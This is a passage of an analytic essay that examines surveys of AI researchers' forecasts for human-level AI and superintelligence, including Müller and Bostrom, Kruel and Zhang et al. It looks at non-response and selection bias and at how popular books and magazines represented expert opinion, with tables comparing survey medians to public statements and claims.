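The overall median of 2040 is the same as the general-intelligence group's, while the other three groups' medians are eight to ten years later. The general-intelligence group supplied 42 percent of the answers because its members were the most willing to reply. Together with the philosophy conference group, it supplied 68 percent, and Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted both groups' meetings. An equally weighted average of the four medians would be 2047.

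The two groups disagreed more about what would happen afterwards. The general-intelligence group thought superintelligence 90 percent likely within thirty years of the first such machine, while the most-cited authors thought it 50 percent likely. The first group gave an average chance of 24 percent to an "existential catastrophe", and the second gave 8 percent. They also disagreed about how to build such a machine. Almost half of the general-intelligence group thought that copying a brain in software would help, while none of the most-cited authors did.

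Alexander Kruel's interviews from 2011 and 2012 show an even larger gap. He asked everyone much the same questions, and the median date was 2031 for researchers in general intelligence and 2062 for other AI researchers. A magazine could have quoted either group accurately and presented its date as the opinion of AI researchers.

People who decline to answer a survey matter as much as those who answer. Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, replied to Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He called talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. The invitation may have put off others who thought like him, because it said the results would go into a forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. It also urged people to answer even if they considered the exercise futile.

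To check for bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and urged them by personal email to respond, and three did. Two of them, from the group of most-cited authors, expected human-level AI around 2025, and the third gave a date decades after the median for the philosophy conference. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show whether they did.

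Of the 100 most-cited authors, 29 replied, and about 15 of those gave 2050 or earlier. The true share for all 100 could be anywhere from about 15 percent, if everyone who didn't reply expected a later date, to about 86 percent, if they all expected 2050 or earlier.

Question wording is another source of error, which later surveys have measured. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) randomly asked machine-learning researchers either for the year matching a given probability, as Müller and Bostrom had done, or for the probability by a given year. Asking for the year produced waits 57 percent shorter, so a wait of fifty years under the second wording would be about twenty-one under the first. Müller and Bostrom's dates are therefore probably earlier than their respondents would have given if asked for probabilities.

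Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey estimated a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2060, and a similar 2016 survey estimated the same chance by 2058. Both were less exposed to bias from the choice of respondents because they invited researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences. Still, only about a fifth of those invited to the 2019 survey replied. Both surveys used stricter definitions than "most professions", which may partly explain the later dates.

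### Statements against surveys

If the people who name dates in public differ from their colleagues, press coverage will misrepresent researchers' views even when it quotes everyone correctly. AI Impacts tested for such a difference by comparing each survey with public predictions from similar people.

| Survey | Median in survey | Median in similar people's statements | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
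| Kruel, general-intelligence researchers | 2031 | 2033 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | 2040 | 2033 | +7 |
| Kruel, other AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | +11 |
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 | +23 |
| Oxford 2011 | 2050 | 2033 to 2062 | within range |
| Klein | 2050 | 2030 to 2062 | within range |
| AI@50 | 2056 | 2051 to 2062 | within range |

AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than voluntary statements do. The likely reason is selection. Someone who expects thinking machines in fifteen years has a reason to write an article or a book about them, and an editor has a reason to print it. Surveys also include people who expect them in eighty years and usually write about something else.

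The effect can be large even if nobody exaggerates. In the 1972 poll, 18 people expected human-level AI within twenty years and 44 expected it later. If each of the 18 had been ten times as likely as each of the others to name a date in public, about 80 percent of the published dates would have fallen within twenty years (180 ÷ 224), although only 29 percent of those polled expected human-level AI that soon. This could explain why the famous predictions of the period are so much bolder than the poll answers.

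The estimated gap of a decade is less certain than the explanation for it. The largest gap, Bainbridge's 23 years, depends on a median of 2062 for people outside AI and futurism, but AI Impacts elsewhere gives 2101 for such people's predictions since 2000. Against 2101, Bainbridge's respondents were 16 years earlier. Only a handful of people are in that category, so neither median is reliable. Kruel's interviews count as both surveys and statements, so they are partly compared with themselves, which shrinks the gap. Public statements often name a year by which AI will surely exist, not the speaker's middle estimate, which would also hide some of the difference. The comparison with AI@50 understates its date, as explained above. Most of these faults make the gap look smaller than it is, so surveys probably did give later dates than statements, but it is hard to say whether the difference was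 five years or fifteen.

### What popular works said, 2005 to 2014

Popular writers of this decade made fewer claims of agreement than Darrach had. *Time*'s 2011 cover story on Kurzweil accurately presented 2029 and 2045 as his own dates. No survey of the period had a median for human-level AI as early as 2029, though the median among Kruel's general-intelligence researchers was close, at 2031. But researchers didn't rule out 2029. The most-cited authors gave a 10 percent chance by 2024 and 50 percent by 2050, and a straight line between the two gives about 18 percent by 2029.

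James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) relied on an informal poll at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, where about two-thirds chose 2050 or earlier for its arrival. The poll fairly reflects opinion at that conference but is a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general, because people who attend such a conference mostly believe that artificial general intelligence is achievable. The most-cited AI researchers gave it an even chance of arriving by 2050.

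Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reported the results of his survey with Müller more cautiously than the book's reputation suggests. Bostrom warned that small samples and self-selection ruled out any strong conclusion, and he thought respondents gave too little probability to late arrival dates. He concluded little more than that human-level AI had a fairly sizable chance of arriving by mid-century, which the survey results support.

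The survey paper went further, stating in its closing section that "the experts" think superintelligence is "likely to come in a few decades". The most-cited authors' median estimates were a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that both happen on that schedule. Later arrivals of human-level AI would add something to the total, but "likely" fits the views of the enthusiasts in the sample better than those of the most-cited authors.

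The opposite claim, that experts dismissed the idea, was just as common. *Time* reported in 2011 that many people considered the singularity a fantasy. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists asked in the *Independent* whether people were taking AI seriously enough. Experts did dismiss the idea in 2006, when four in five voters at AI@50 said that full simulation of human intelligence was more than fifty years away or would never happen.

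By 2013, few survey respondents still ruled out human-level AI. Only 7 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 50 percent, and 28 said it would never reach 90 percent. Some of the change is because the survey asked about an easier target than earlier ones had. Some may also be because skeptics like Dreyfus were missing, since most of the leading researchers didn't reply. They may have thought little of the survey, been too busy or overlooked the email.

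The table sets the main claims beside what researchers said.

| Claim | Source | What researchers said when asked | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers commonly expect human-level AI in about 15 years | *Life*, 1970 | 29% said 20 years or less (1972) | not borne out |
| All agree that it will come | *Life*, 1970 | The poll had no "never" | untested; contradicted by skeptics in the same article |
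| Intelligent machines are on the way | *IEEE Spectrum*, 1974 | Useful products by the 1980s, human-level thought "still remote" | true of opinion about products only |
| Early researchers all thought it was near | Common belief today | 40% said more than 50 years (1972) | not borne out |
| Many people think it a fantasy | *Time*, 2011 | 41% "never" in 2006; 4% in 2012–13, on an easier target | borne out in 2006, doubtful by 2013 |
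| Most researchers expect it by 2050 | Barrat, 2013 | Even odds by 2050 among the most-cited authors | true of one conference |
| A sizable chance by mid-century | Bostrom, 2014 | Medians of 2040 to 2050 | borne out among those who replied |
| Experts think superintelligence likely within decades | Müller and Bostrom's paper | 90% within 30 years of the first machine among enthusiasts, 50% among the most-cited | overstated |
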